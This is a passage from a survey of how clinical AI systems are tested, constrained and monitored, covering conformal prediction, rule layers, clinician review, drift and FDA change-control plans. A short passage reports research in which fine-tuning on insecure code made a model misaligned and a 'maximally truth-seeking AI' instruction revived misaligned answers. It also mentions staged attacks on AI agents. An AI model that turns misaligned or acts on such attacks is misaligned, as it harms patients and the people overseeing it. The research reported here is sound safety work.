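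A system can also give harmful advice during a case and still reach the correct answer at the end. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) replayed 300 cases step by step: 96 heart admissions at a Chinese hospital, 96 at an American one and 108 teaching cases. At each step, the system received only the results available by then and its own earlier decisions, and had to recommend tests, treatment and where the patient should go next. Annotators with clinical backgrounds rated the decisions in a sample of cases for potential harm, and senior physicians settled the largest disagreements.

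Of the Chinese hospital cases in which the systems reached an acceptable final diagnosis, 55.2% included at least one decision with moderate or severe potential harm (95% confidence interval 42.9% to 66.9%). The figure was 76.2% for the American admissions and 39.6% for the teaching cases. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the strongest models of mid-2026, reached an acceptable diagnosis in 91.6% of the Chinese cases, but 35.2% of those included a potentially unsafe decision.

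The most common fault was leaving out something urgent, such as a treatment the patient needed that day. A test that scores only the final diagnosis can't detect this. At the Chinese hospital, 23% of decisions at admission and 29% of those just before discharge were potentially unsafe. An average stay involved nearly five decisions, so more than half of the correctly diagnosed cases could include at least one unsafe decision.

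These figures describe what could have happened if staff had followed the advice, and no patient was affected. Clinicians also disagree about harm. In a pilot, ten annotators rated the same 50 errors, and their agreement on whether the potential harm was at least moderate was only slightly better than chance (a kappa of 0.16, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). A language model couldn't replace them because it rated 50% of decisions as potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% for the clinicians. The published rates cover only AI systems, so they don't show whether the treating doctors did better.

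None of these tests included the people who use the answers. Bean and colleagues included them in a randomised study, in which members of the public worked through medical scenarios with either a language model or sources of their own choice. The models did well when the researchers tested them alone, but people using them did no better than the comparison group. The models date from 2024, and current ones may be better at eliciting facts that patients leave out.

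Professional users don't reliably filter out bad advice either. Chen and colleagues cite a study of a language model used in African primary care, in which 67 of 115 actively harmful recommendations ended up in the final clinical record. They also cite trials in which giving doctors access to a model did not necessarily improve their diagnoses, but giving them a structured way of working with it could. A developer therefore has to test the model and its users together to predict what will happen to patients.

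### What each means of control changes

Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour more than any other method in this section. It caused the misalignment in Epifano's model and later removed most of it. Clinical developers who use it should compare the model's written answers before and after fine-tuning, both on subjects the training examples cover and on subjects they don't.

Instructions require fewer resources than methods that change a model's parameters, but models don't always follow them. Epstein instructed every model to answer strictly by Australian rules and to decline if it could not. The models still gave wrong answers instead of declining in 6.6% to 47.8% of results, depending on the model. Of the 153 wrong answers from July whose origin he could trace, 22% gave another country's rule despite the instruction, and 66% gave an outdated Australian rule. A model can't follow an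 instruction to use the current rule if its training data contained only the old one.

A harmless instruction can also have an unexpected effect on a fine-tuned model. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code while instructing it to be malicious, a technique meant to stop the bad behaviour from spreading to ordinary use. The technique worked when the trained model ran without instructions. But telling the model that it was a "maximally truth-seeking AI" brought back misaligned answers, while the original GPT-4.1 did not give such answers when told the same thing. Developers should therefore repeat the safety tests when they change the wording of a product's standing instructions.

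Specific corrections fix more errors than general ones. Chen and colleagues stopped 150 cases at the first serious error and gave the system different kinds of feedback. Telling it only to reconsider fixed the error in 24.8% of cases, while stating the problem, the right action and the reason fixed it in 73.6%. But a new, unrelated unsafe decision followed within two steps of 30.2% of the detailed corrections, compared with 19.7% of the instructions to reconsider. One possible reason is that the system kept relying on the correction after new test results had made it out of date. Only 39.6% of cases ended with the error fixed, a defensible decision and no new danger, so a doctor who corrects such a system has to keep checking it.

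Supplying source documents is the best-supported way to correct factual errors. In AusClinBench, 765 answers were wrong when the model had only the question, and 684 of them (89%) became right when Epstein added the rule. But he had chosen exactly the right passage each time, and on 37 questions it contained part of the answer word for word. A real product has to find the passage itself, and he did not test what happens if it retrieves the wrong one. In the July test, letting the ten models search the web raised their accuracy to between 84% and 95%, so the benefit doesn't depend entirely on hand-picked passages.

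Giving a model the relevant rule doesn't guarantee that the model will apply it. The answer to one question depended on a clause that allowed an exception in exceptional circumstances. Of 28 models, 11 answered correctly without the guideline text and 15 with it. The 13 that were wrong with the text all said that no exception applied. Supplying a guideline may also not help when the guideline makes no recommendation. On five vaccination questions where the evidence was too weak for a recommendation, 82% of the answers given without the guideline text made one anyway. For such cases, a developer can put fixed protocols around the model so that its output alone doesn't decide the patient's care.

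Fixing the model version keeps earlier test results relevant, because a newer version isn't always better. Kimi K3 scored 78.1% on AusClinBench, well above Kimi K2.6 at 61.8%, but Qwen 3.8 Max scored 57.4%, below the older Qwen 3.7 Max at 64.7%, though that drop could be due to chance. A model could still run differently under the same version name. Three companies ran Kimi K2.6 for Epstein's tests, and he could not record the numerical precision each one used. The model's supplier may also withdraw or change a version that a product depends on.

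A fixed model's knowledge goes out of date as medical guidelines change. On one question about a recent vaccine recommendation for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander adults, all 28 models answered wrongly without help, and 25 of them gave the earlier recommendation. When given the new text, all 28 answered correctly. A developer can therefore leave the model unchanged and update the documents, but someone has to make sure the documents are current. Epstein's answer key for rheumatic fever came from a 2017 review, although the national guideline had changed in 2020. His automatic check for outdated sources missed this, and the benchmark at first marked 19 models wrong for giving the current guidance.

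## Limiting what the system can do

A hospital can use a model safely without knowing everything it might do if the surrounding software keeps the model's worst answers from reaching patients. The pneumonia team could have made the asthma pattern harmless without changing the network by adding a rule that sent every patient with asthma to a doctor, whatever risk the network predicted. But someone would have had to think of asthma first, and controls differ in how much the developer must know in advance.

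### Refusing inputs and referring uncertain cases

The simplest control checks the input before the model receives it, as the hip-fracture detector's filter for metal implants does. A check can also compare each value with the ranges recorded in the training data. The pneumonia database had no recorded heart rates between 40 and 120, so this check would have rejected every patient with a normal pulse. The model would have been useless, but the hospital would have learned at once that something was wrong with the data. Range checks miss patients whose values are individually ordinary but unusual in combination.

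When a patient resembles the training cases but is still hard to classify, the system can abstain, withholding its answer and referring the case to a person. One sign of a hard case is that equally good models disagree about it. The five algorithms that Magalhães and Chiavegatto Filho compared disagreed on 22% of COVID-19 patients and were all wrong on another 11.5%. If a hospital referred every disagreement to a doctor, the models would handle the other 78% of patients with an error rate of 11.5 ÷ 78, or 14.7%, because this rule would miss the mistakes that all five models share.

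A developer can also use one model's risk score and refer every patient above a cut-off to a doctor. With a lower cut-off, the system handles fewer patients and makes fewer mistakes with them. The rule sets that Ambrosino and colleagues built for pneumonia show how steep this trade-off can be. The table assumes that the system sends home the patients it predicts to be at low risk and refers the rest.

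| Cost of a missed death, relative to a false alert | Share of patients the system handles alone | Death rate among them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 9.8% |
| 10 | 67% | 3.0% |
| 30 | 35% | 1.0% |

To reach the clinicians' target of about 1%, the system has to refer nearly two-thirds of patients, and the death rate could still be higher at home than it was in hospital.

Referral reduces mistakes only if the doctor does better than the model on the referred cases, which tend to be the harder ones. Suppose a model would be wrong about 80 of 1,000 patients, and the hospital refers the 200 cases with the least certain predictions, which include 50 of those mistakes. Referral doesn't catch the other 30, because the model's predictions for those patients were more certain. If the doctor is wrong about 10% of the 200 referred cases, the total falls to 30 + 20 = 50 mistakes. If the doctor is wrong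 about 25% of them, the total is 30 + 50 = 80, the same as without referral.

Confident mistakes are most likely on unfamiliar inputs. An image classifier's probabilities add up to 100% whatever the input, so it may report high confidence in a diagnosis even when given a photograph of a shoe. Language models can decline to answer, but they do so unreliably. Even Claude Haiku 5.5, which often declined in Epstein's test, was wrong in 31% of the answers it gave.

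### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers, and states how often the set will contain the right one. Vazquez and Facelli (2022), in *Conformal Prediction in Clinical Medical Sciences*, explain that it works with any learning algorithm, so the developer doesn't need to know how the model reaches its answers. In the version that takes the least computing, the developer trains the model once and sets aside labelled cases that played no part in training. These are called the calibration set, although the method doesn't adjust the model's predicted risks. With 999 calibration cases and a target of 90%, the steps are:

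1. Give each calibration case a score for how badly the model's output fits the true label. A common choice is 1 minus the probability the model gave to that label.
2. Sort the 999 scores from smallest to largest and use the 900th as the cut-off.
3. For a new patient, calculate the score that each possible label would have if it were the true one.
4. Return every label whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

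If the cut-off is 0.85, the set includes every diagnosis that the model gives a probability of at least 15%, as in these three invented patients with breathing failure.

| Heart failure | Pneumonia | Chronic lung disease | Set returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 3% | 2% | Heart failure |
| 55% | 37% | 8% | Heart failure or pneumonia |
| 40% | 33% | 27% | All three |

A hospital could let the system answer for the first patient and refer the other two.

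If nothing distinguishes the new patient from the 999 calibration cases, the patient's true score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places when all the scores are ranked. In 900 of those places it is at or below the cut-off, so the set contains the right answer with a probability of 900 ÷ 1,000, or 90%.

This argument requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the 1,000 cases is equally likely. The assumption fails if the new patient comes from a hospital with a different scanner or mix of illnesses, or if clinical practice has changed since the developer collected the calibration cases. The 90% figure then no longer holds, and the software gives no warning. The developer can restore it by collecting new calibration cases at that hospital and recalculating the cut-off, without retraining the model.

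Even when the assumption holds, the 90% is an average. If the sets contain the right answer for 94% of patients in nine-tenths of the population and 54% in the remaining tenth, the overall coverage is

0.9 × 94% + 0.1 × 54% = 90%

The method meets its guarantee but fails for nearly half of the smaller group, which might be the patients with a rare form of the disease.

Coverage can also vary with the size of the set. Suppose 40% of patients receive a set of every possible diagnosis, which always includes the right one, and the other 60% receive a single diagnosis. Total coverage reaches 90% even if the single diagnoses are right only 83% of the time (50 ÷ 60), so a doctor who reads "90% coverage" beside a single diagnosis will trust it too much.

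The usual remedy for unequal groups is Mondrian conformal prediction, which calculates a separate cut-off for each group or label. Vazquez and Facelli consider it a good choice when some outcomes are much rarer than others. The method needs enough calibration cases in every group. If the target is 90% coverage, the true coverage with 999 cases will usually lie between about 88% and 92%, but with 99 it can easily be anywhere from 83% to 95%. With fewer than nine, the only way to guarantee 90% is to return every label. The developer also has to know who belongs to each group, so the method can't protect a subgroup that nobody has recorded.

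A model that has learned very little can meet the target too, by returning large sets. One study that Vazquez and Facelli review predicted whether mild memory and thinking problems would progress to dementia. Its sets contained the right answer as often as the target required, but the researchers thought the method had to become more efficient before clinics could use it. Another study predicted breast cancer survival with four kinds of model and discarded the predictions that conformal prediction marked as unreliable. Accuracy, sensitivity and specificity rose for all four, though someone would still have to decide what to do for the patients whose predictions were discarded.

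The review found only 14 clinical studies, most of which did not involve practising clinicians. One used the records of 6,387 people with severe abdominal pain to show which of nine conditions the model was likely to confuse, but its researchers did not report testing whether this helped doctors. The mathematics of conformal prediction is therefore much better established than its value in a clinic.

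### Fixed rules around a model

Showing the doctor a set of possible diagnoses gives a warning but doesn't limit what the system can do. A firm limit is especially useful for a language model, which can easily go beyond its intended use. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) found that two popular language models readily gave advice resembling that of a regulated medical device across a range of scenarios. The developer has to put the limit in separate software because instructions to the model are unreliable, as Epstein's results on declining showed.

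*ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a layer of fixed rules to check each action that a language model drafts for tasks like arranging a patient's move to a nursing facility. Before anything happens, the layer checks that the model has permission, each claim points to a source in the record, the action follows hospital policy, nothing required is missing and a named person is responsible. It then approves the action, returns it for revision, blocks it or passes it to a person. High-risk orders remain drafts until a clinician signs them.

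This layer is far easier for an assessor to predict than the language model is, because the same proposal, patient data and version of the rules always give the same verdict. This works well for measurable conditions, such as a mean arterial pressure below 65 for more than 15 minutes. But some rules depend on what a doctor wrote in a note, and the layer may need another learned component to interpret the text. Wu and colleagues use abstention here too, sending low-confidence interpretations for revision or to a person, and suggest 0.9 as a starting cut-off. A misreading made with high confidence can still pass this check.

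Blocking rules act only on what the model proposes, so they also can't catch omissions, such as the urgent steps that systems left out in Chen and colleagues' replayed cases. A completeness rule can catch an omission only if somebody has listed the missing step as required for that kind of patient.

Wu and colleagues built their prototype on past hospital records and claim no safety benefit in live care. They also describe an earlier system that intercepted all 162 staged attacks on a group of AI agents. Its developers didn't test it on harmless messages, so a filter that blocked everything would have scored as well. A useful test of a rule layer has to measure how many good actions it stops as well as how many bad ones.

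Rules can also limit the evidence that a decision may use. In *Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Using Meta-Predicates and Domain-Specific Languages*, Bouzinier, Trifonov and colleagues (2026) label each piece of evidence by its purpose, field, biological scale and how it was obtained. Software then rejects any rule that uses a forbidden kind of evidence before the rule is run on any case. In their demonstration, a protocol selected 55 of 5.6 million genetic variants as possibly harmful. The protocol checks each variant against the rules in order, and the first rule that applies determines the result, so a reviewer can see which rule selected the variant.

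This makes the reasoning easy to check, but a system can still make a bad decision from appropriate evidence. The rule that linked asthma to lower risk would probably have passed the check, because a history of asthma is appropriate to consider in pneumonia.

### UpDoc and the insulin protocol

UpDoc, a phone app that adjusts insulin doses for adults with type 2 diabetes, keeps the dose decision out of the conversation with the patient, according to the FDA's clearance documents (2025). A clinician first enters the insulin type, the starting and maximum doses, the target blood glucose and the rule for adjusting the dose. The patient then reports glucose readings, meals, doses taken and symptoms by typing, chatting or speaking. Separate software calculates the next dose solely from the clinician's protocol.

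A single adjustment can't exceed 20% unless the clinician sets another limit. If the patient reports a symptom that the protocol doesn't cover, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention, so the developer doesn't have to foresee every symptom.

The fixed protocol limits the effect of a conversational error but doesn't eliminate it. If the software mishears a glucose reading of 115 as 215, the protocol will calculate correctly from the wrong number, and a dose of 40 units could rise to 48. If such errors recurred, two more increases would take the dose to 69 units. Clinicians can allow increases as often as every three days with some insulins, so the maximum dose is the firmer protection. The lock also works only if the software records the symptom.

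UpDoc and the US health department appear to disagree about whether the FDA has authorised a device that uses generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. UpDoc (2026) announced on 25 June that it had the first cleared software device that uses language models to talk to patients. In September, a department spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none enabled by generative AI.

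FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database (2025) shows that the agency received application K253281 on 29 September 2025 and cleared UpDoc on 23 December as a drug dose calculator. The clearance documents mention a "Conversation Service" with voice and chat, but not a language model or generative AI. According to *The Weekly Inference*, a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe, the language model handles the conversation while a fixed algorithm sets the dose. The most likely explanation is that the FDA classed the product by its calculator, and doesn't think that using a language model to collect patients' data makes it a generative AI device. This is an inference, because the spokesperson's quoted statement doesn't mention UpDoc.

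The clearance also provides little evidence of how well the conversation works for patients, because UpDoc's maker did no clinical testing. The agency relied on software, cybersecurity and usability tests, and on the app's similarity to d-Nav, an earlier insulin calculator. According to FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, the usability studies showed that patients and clinicians could operate the app safely. The changes the agency approved in advance must keep the dosing logic deterministic, so that the same inputs always produce the same dose. None of this is evidence that a language model could safely choose the dose itself.

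### Review by clinicians

Many developers rely on a clinician to catch what the other controls miss. This is less reliable than it sounds because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when one's own judgement or other evidence contradicts it.

The randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues gives an idea of the cost. The standard model's predictions raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and the biased models' predictions lowered it by 11.3. Assuming the two effects stay the same when clinicians see a mixture, the gains and losses cancel when the share p of biased predictions satisfies

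2.9 × (1 − p) = 11.3 × p, so p ≈ 20%

If more than about a fifth of the predictions were biased, these clinicians would have done better with no AI at all.

Clinicians who use language models let errors through too. In the African primary care study that Chen and colleagues cite, they let through 58% of the actively harmful recommendations. A structured way of working with a model could help doctors more than access alone, so how the hospital arranges clinicians' review may matter as much as whether it requires one.

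Review works best when the reviewer can see the fault and knows something that contradicts it. The pneumonia doctors might well have accepted a low score for one asthma patient if they had seen only the score and not a readable rule. For the same reason, a doctor can probably check a drafted answer more easily when the relevant guideline appears beside it.

Omissions are harder to catch, because the draft contains nothing visibly wrong. The reviewer has to work out independently what the patient needs, which uses up much of the time the system was supposed to save. A hospital can ask doctors to record their own judgement before they see the model's output, but that takes time too. Review is also unreliable where clinicians disagree about which errors are harmful, as Chen and colleagues' annotators did.

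The number of cases people have to review also matters. Epic's first sepsis model could require 109 evaluations for each sepsis case found, and few people would examine the 109th alert as carefully as the first. UpDoc instead prompts a clinician's review at specific moments, such as after repeated dose reductions.

Regulators may consider a system less risky if a clinician supervises it. The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, requests comments on how to assess the risk of such products. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the paper distinguishes functions that clinicians continuously supervise from those that act alone. That distinction is reasonable only if the supervision catches errors, which a developer can measure.

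A developer can measure how many errors reviewers catch by putting known errors among ordinary drafts in a simulated session. If they catch 80 of 100, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate is about 72% to 88%. If the model writes 1,000 messages a week and 2% are harmful, a catch rate of 80% would let four of the 20 harmful messages reach patients each week. At the rate in the African study, about 40%, about 12 would reach them. The test should include omissions as well as false statements. The measured catch rate may be too high, because reviewers who know they are being tested are likely to read more carefully than they would at the end of a clinic.

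## Monitoring and updating a system in use

A hospital may use a system for years after testing it, while patients, equipment and treatments change and the manufacturer releases new versions. Someone has to notice when the original test results no longer apply, often before anyone knows which patients were really ill.

### What changes around a model

Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs, outputs or accuracy. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds. In covariate shift, the mix of patients changes, as when a company trains a glucose monitor on obese younger men and then sells it to older men who are not obese. In concept drift, the relationship between patients' characteristics and the outcome changes.

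A hypothetical model shows why the difference matters. It gives patients under 65 a 10% risk of complications and older patients a 40% risk, and it raises an alert for every older patient. Both risk estimates are correct at release.

| | Patients aged 65 or over | Average predicted risk | Actual complication rate | Patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At release | 20% | 16% | 16% | 20% |
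| More older patients arrive | 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| A new treatment halves everyone's risk | 20% | 16% | 8% | 20% |

When more older patients arrive, the model still predicts each patient's risk correctly, but staff receive two and a half times as many alerts. After the new treatment, the inputs and alerts look exactly as they did at release, but every predicted risk is twice what it should be, so the error shows up only in the outcomes. EuroSCORE's growing overestimate of deaths after heart surgery looks like a slower version of this problem. Covariate shift can also lower accuracy if the model predicts poorly for the new patients, since real models are seldom right about every kind of patient.

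Changes in equipment and records can make a model's predictions wrong even when the patients stay the same. If a laboratory switches its blood urea results from milligrams per decilitre to millimoles per litre, the numbers fall to about a third of their old values, and a pneumonia model would score patients with failing kidneys as if their kidneys were healthy. Such changes are usually sudden, which makes them easier to spot than a gradual change in patients.

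Clinicians also change how they work once they have the system. The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) discussed this at a February 2026 workshop in its AI Airlock programme, where regulators, clinicians and companies worked through problems with three real products. One of them, NHS Safe Summarisation, uses a language model to write summaries of patients' notes that clinicians can edit. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop* reports that participants doubted clinicians would keep checking thoroughly as they got used to the tool. These are the participants' judgements, not measurements or MHRA policy. But if a model writes 20 harmful drafts a week and the share that reviewers catch falls from 80% to 60%, the number reaching patients doubles from four to eight, even though the model hasn't changed.

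### When a successful alert looks like a mistake

A system can also change the outcomes a hospital uses to judge it. Suppose 60 of 1,000 patients will deteriorate without extra treatment. The model raises an alert for 100 patients, including 40 of those 60.

| | Nobody acts on the alerts | Treatment prevents half of the cases with an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who deteriorate after an alert | 40 | 20 |
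| Patients who deteriorate without an alert | 20 | 20 |
| Apparent positive predictive value | 40% | 20% |
| Apparent sensitivity | 67% | 50% |

The model and its alerts are the same in both columns. The alerts led to treatment that kept 20 patients from deteriorating, so each of those patients now counts as a false alarm. If treatment had prevented all 40 cases, every alert would count as a false alarm.

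Retraining on these records would repeat the asthma mistake. The new model would stop raising alerts for these patients, and they would lose the treatment that kept them well.

Alerts can also make a model look better than it is. If doctors order a diagnostic test only for patients with an alert, many of the cases the model misses go undiagnosed, so its apparent sensitivity rises.

The hospital can reduce the confusion by recording what staff did after each alert and comparing outcomes only among patients who received similar care. The clearest check is to withhold alerts from a small random group of patients. Withholding them is hard to justify once there is good evidence that the alerts help, because the patients in that group would lose the benefit.

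### What a hospital can monitor

Some signals are available immediately. Software can count missing values, compare this week's inputs with the training data, and track the distribution of scores and how often the system raises an alert or abstains. These checks would catch the change in urea units within hours. Participants in the MHRA workshop suggested also tracking how long clinicians spend reviewing each output and how often they give feedback, though shorter reviews may only mean that clinicians have become quicker.

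A second model can grade a language model's outputs. The workshop participants thought this practical but warned that both models might miss the same errors.

None of these signals measures accuracy. In the earlier example of a hospital where 2% of 1,000 patients have the condition, a model with 90% sensitivity and specificity raises 116 alerts. If its sensitivity falls to 80%, it raises 114. Chance alone typically moves the count by about ten either way. A hospital that tracked only the number of alerts would therefore not notice that the model was missing twice as many sick patients.

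To measure accuracy, the hospital needs confirmed diagnoses. It can check positive predictive value by following up only the patients with alerts. Measuring sensitivity takes more work because the hospital also has to find the patients the model missed. Checking calibration requires outcomes for patients at every level of predicted risk. The hospital has to repeat each measurement for the subgroups that matter.

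### How long it takes to notice a fall

Suppose a model's sensitivity has dropped from 90% to 80%. The hospital wants an 80% chance of detecting the drop, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. The number of confirmed cases it needs is about

n = [(1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.842 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) ÷ (0.9 − 0.8)]² ≈ 69

The 1.645 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.842 from the 80% chance of detection. With two true cases a day, the hospital needs about five weeks to collect 69 and then has to wait for the last diagnoses. By then the model has missed about seven more patients than it would have at its old sensitivity. For a subgroup that makes up a tenth of the cases, the same check takes almost a year.

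A 5% false-alarm rate is also too high for continuous use. A hospital that tests every batch of 69 cases runs about ten tests a year, and the chance of at least one false alarm in that year is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. Lowering the rate to 1% per test cuts the yearly chance to about 7%, but each test then needs 107 cases, which take nearly eight weeks to collect.

Hospitals can shorten the wait by pooling results. If 20 hospitals of this size use the same product and a faulty update lowers its sensitivity everywhere, together they collect 69 cases in under two days. Pooling doesn't help if sensitivity drops at only one of the 20, because the combined sensitivity then falls by half a percentage point, which would take more than a year and a half to detect. The hospitals therefore also have to compare their results with one another.

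### What recalls and incident reports reveal

Few hospitals publish results from this kind of monitoring, so most of what is known about devices in use comes from official records. These include records of recalls, in which a manufacturer corrects or removes a product. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices cleared by the FDA to the agency's recall database and found 182 recall events involving 60 of the devices (6.3%). Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of the recall events.

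Of the 182 recall events, 43.4% came within a year of clearance, about twice the share reported for all devices cleared through the same route. That suggests many faults were present at release and missed in testing. But devices cleared recently have had time only for early recalls, which inflates the figure. The count also includes every pairing of a recall with a device, so one fault could count several times, and it excludes software updates that the manufacturer didn't label as recalls.

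Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. Ren, Zheng and colleagues found a similar pattern among 903 devices, of which manufacturers had recalled 43 (*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026).

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
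| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

Adjusting for other differences between the devices made the link between missing study information and recalls much weaker. Devices missing this information then had an estimated 39% higher rate of recall, but the plausible range ran from 16% lower to three and a half times as high. Whether the product included hardware mattered more. Manufacturers recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with a device and 2.1% of standalone software, so many of the recalls may have had little to do with a learned model.

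Ren and colleagues also searched the FDA's database of adverse events and safety notices from 18 European countries. The most common problem they found among recalled devices was that people had not used the product as its manufacturer expected. Of the 43 recalled devices, 22 did not appear in either source, so a hospital that waited for public reports would have had no warning about them before the recall.

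Babic and colleagues studied the FDA database and found 943 reports about AI devices between 2010 and 2023. A home glucose monitor and a system that identifies microbes accounted for 594 of them. The researchers state that fewer than five devices produced over 98% of the reports, but in their own breakdown the four most reported product types account for only 82%. By either figure, the database contains almost nothing about most AI devices.

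The reports are also hard to interpret. None gave the location of the event, and 32% gave no date. Two described deaths, but both indicated that the device was not responsible. A large number of reports may only mean that a product has many users or a conscientious manufacturer, and the database doesn't record how often people use each device. A remote patient monitor had only two reports, but both described emergency alerts that failed to reach staff.

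A more basic reason the database is unsuited to detecting drift is that each report concerns one event. If a model gives a patient an 80% risk of a disease and the patient turns out not to have it, the model may still be right, since one in five such patients should not have it. Babic and colleagues point out that the error can be seen only in a group. If the model gives 100 patients an 80% risk and only 30 have the disease, it is badly calibrated, but no individual patient's case would prompt a report.

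### Which devices to monitor

In 2025 the FDA asked for comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in use. According to Medical Device Network (2025), the agency said that tests on past data were not designed to predict behaviour in changing conditions. Regulators and researchers broadly agree on that point but disagree about how many devices need special monitoring.

*Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (Coleman and Pencina, 2025) proposes concentrating surveillance on devices that are both unpredictable and able to cause significant harm. It defines a device as unpredictable if it can give different outputs for identical inputs, whether immediately or after a long interval. Devices that adapt to new data would undergo their original tests again, at intervals that lengthen if the results stay stable. For devices with built-in randomness, such as language models, hospitals would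 collect errors and safety events from routine care and compare them through a shared registry. The existing safety system would cover all other devices.

They mainly argue that the FDA lacks the staff to monitor everything and that expensive requirements would favour large hospitals over small ones. Suppose a hospital uses 40 AI products and a clinician needs ten minutes to confirm each case. Confirming 69 cases for every product would take 460 hours, not including the time spent looking for missed cases.

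The proposal's weakness is its definition, which treats a locked risk score as predictable even if its accuracy is falling. Coleman and Pencina cite the poor results of Epic's first sepsis model at Michigan as a notorious AI error, but that model was a form of logistic regression, so the proposal would not have required extra monitoring for it. The existing safety system would probably have missed the problem too, because it records individual events.

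Repeating the original tests has a similar limit, because a locked model will get the same score on the same data however much the hospital's patients have changed. Coleman and Pencina allow hospitals to add their own data to the tests, which would help. In 2023, Pencina and other researchers called for repeated local validation.

Babic and colleagues want manufacturers of every AI device, including those with locked models, to tell the regulator each quarter about any significant change in the training data or conditions of use. This would cost less than reviewing cases. But manufacturers can report only the changes they know about, and Babic and colleagues accept that the patient population may change without a manufacturer noticing.

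The case for monitoring every device is strongest for automatic checks of inputs and outputs, which cost little once a hospital has set them up. Clinicians' time is scarcer, so it makes sense to spend it on the devices that could do the most harm, as Coleman and Pencina propose. But the choice of devices should depend on whether their accuracy could fall, not on whether their output varies.

### Agreeing on updates in advance

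When monitoring reveals a problem or new data arrive, the manufacturer may want to retrain the model. A significant change to a medical device normally requires a new application to the FDA. A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer describe future changes in its first application and make them later without applying again. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that Congress authorised such plans on condition that the device remains safe and effective.

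The FDA's current advice is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which is final but non-binding guidance. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes the three parts a plan needs.

The description of modifications lists specific, verifiable changes, such as fewer false alarms or support for another camera. It states whether each update will be automatic or manual, and whether it will go to every customer or only to certain hospitals. The changes must stay within the device's intended use.

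The modification protocol describes how the manufacturer will make, test and release each change. It covers the new data, the parts of the model that may change and the scores the new version must reach. The manufacturer must keep its test cases separate from the training data and check that performance has not worsened in areas the update was not meant to affect. It must also plan how to monitor the new version and when to return to the old one.

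The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including bias, both separately and in combination.

The previous version of the guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), gives the example of a device that monitors intensive-care patients and sounds an alarm when their condition becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain the device to reduce false alarms, and promises that sensitivity will stay within a fixed margin of the original's. According to Brown and Szewczyk, the 2025 version includes the same example.

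The FDA gives no numbers, so suppose the original sensitivity is 90% and the margin is three percentage points. The retrained model detects 895 of 1,000 unstable patients, or 89.5%. The lower limit of the one-sided 95% confidence interval is

0.895 − 1.645 × √(0.895 × 0.105 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 87.9%

The lower limit is above 87%, so the model passes. If it also raises significantly fewer false alarms, the manufacturer can release it after updating the labeling and informing users. With only 200 test patients, the same 89.5% would have a lower limit of 85.9%, so the manufacturer could not release the update under the plan.

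In the FDA's other scenario, the manufacturer retrains the model, finds that it can now predict instability before it begins, and wants to advertise this ability. The manufacturer needs a new application because the plan did not mention the ability and contains no method for testing it.

A manufacturer also needs a new application if it makes a change listed in the plan but departs from the protocol. In another of the FDA's examples, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as planned, but has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one it had specified.

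Few devices had such plans when the guidance appeared. Carvalho (2025, *Predetermined Change Control Plans*) counted 15 among the 1,016 AI devices the FDA had authorised by the end of 2024, or 1.5%. The number of devices has since grown to 1,357, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, and newer products such as UpDoc also have plans, so the current share may be higher.

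### New errors from a better model

A retrained model can be more accurate overall but misclassify patients whom the old model classified correctly. Suppose a manufacturer tests both versions on the same 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have a rare form of the disease.

| | Old version correct | New version correct |
|---|---|---|
| 950 other patients | 855 (90%) | 890 (94%) |
| 50 patients with the rare form | 45 (90%) | 30 (60%) |
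| All patients | 900 (90%) | 920 (92%) |

The update corrects at least 35 errors and introduces at least 15 new ones. Doctors who had learned to trust the system with the rare form would have no reason to start doubting it. The protocol's check for worsening elsewhere catches this only if the manufacturer tests the rare form separately.

New errors can also appear without any such pattern. Because training runs vary, a retrained model would reverse some decisions even if the new data added no information. The manufacturer should therefore compare the old and new versions patient by patient. In its 2024 guidance, the FDA asks whether a manufacturer will rerun earlier patients' data through the updated model, and whether it will tell users if the results differ in a clinically important way.

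Participants in the MHRA workshop also worried that small changes could add up. If each update may lose up to two percentage points of sensitivity compared with the previous version, five updates can take a model from 90% to 80% without breaking the rule. The FDA's patient-monitoring example prevents this for sensitivity by always comparing the updated device with the original. This would not prevent a gradual change in how much clinicians rely on the system.

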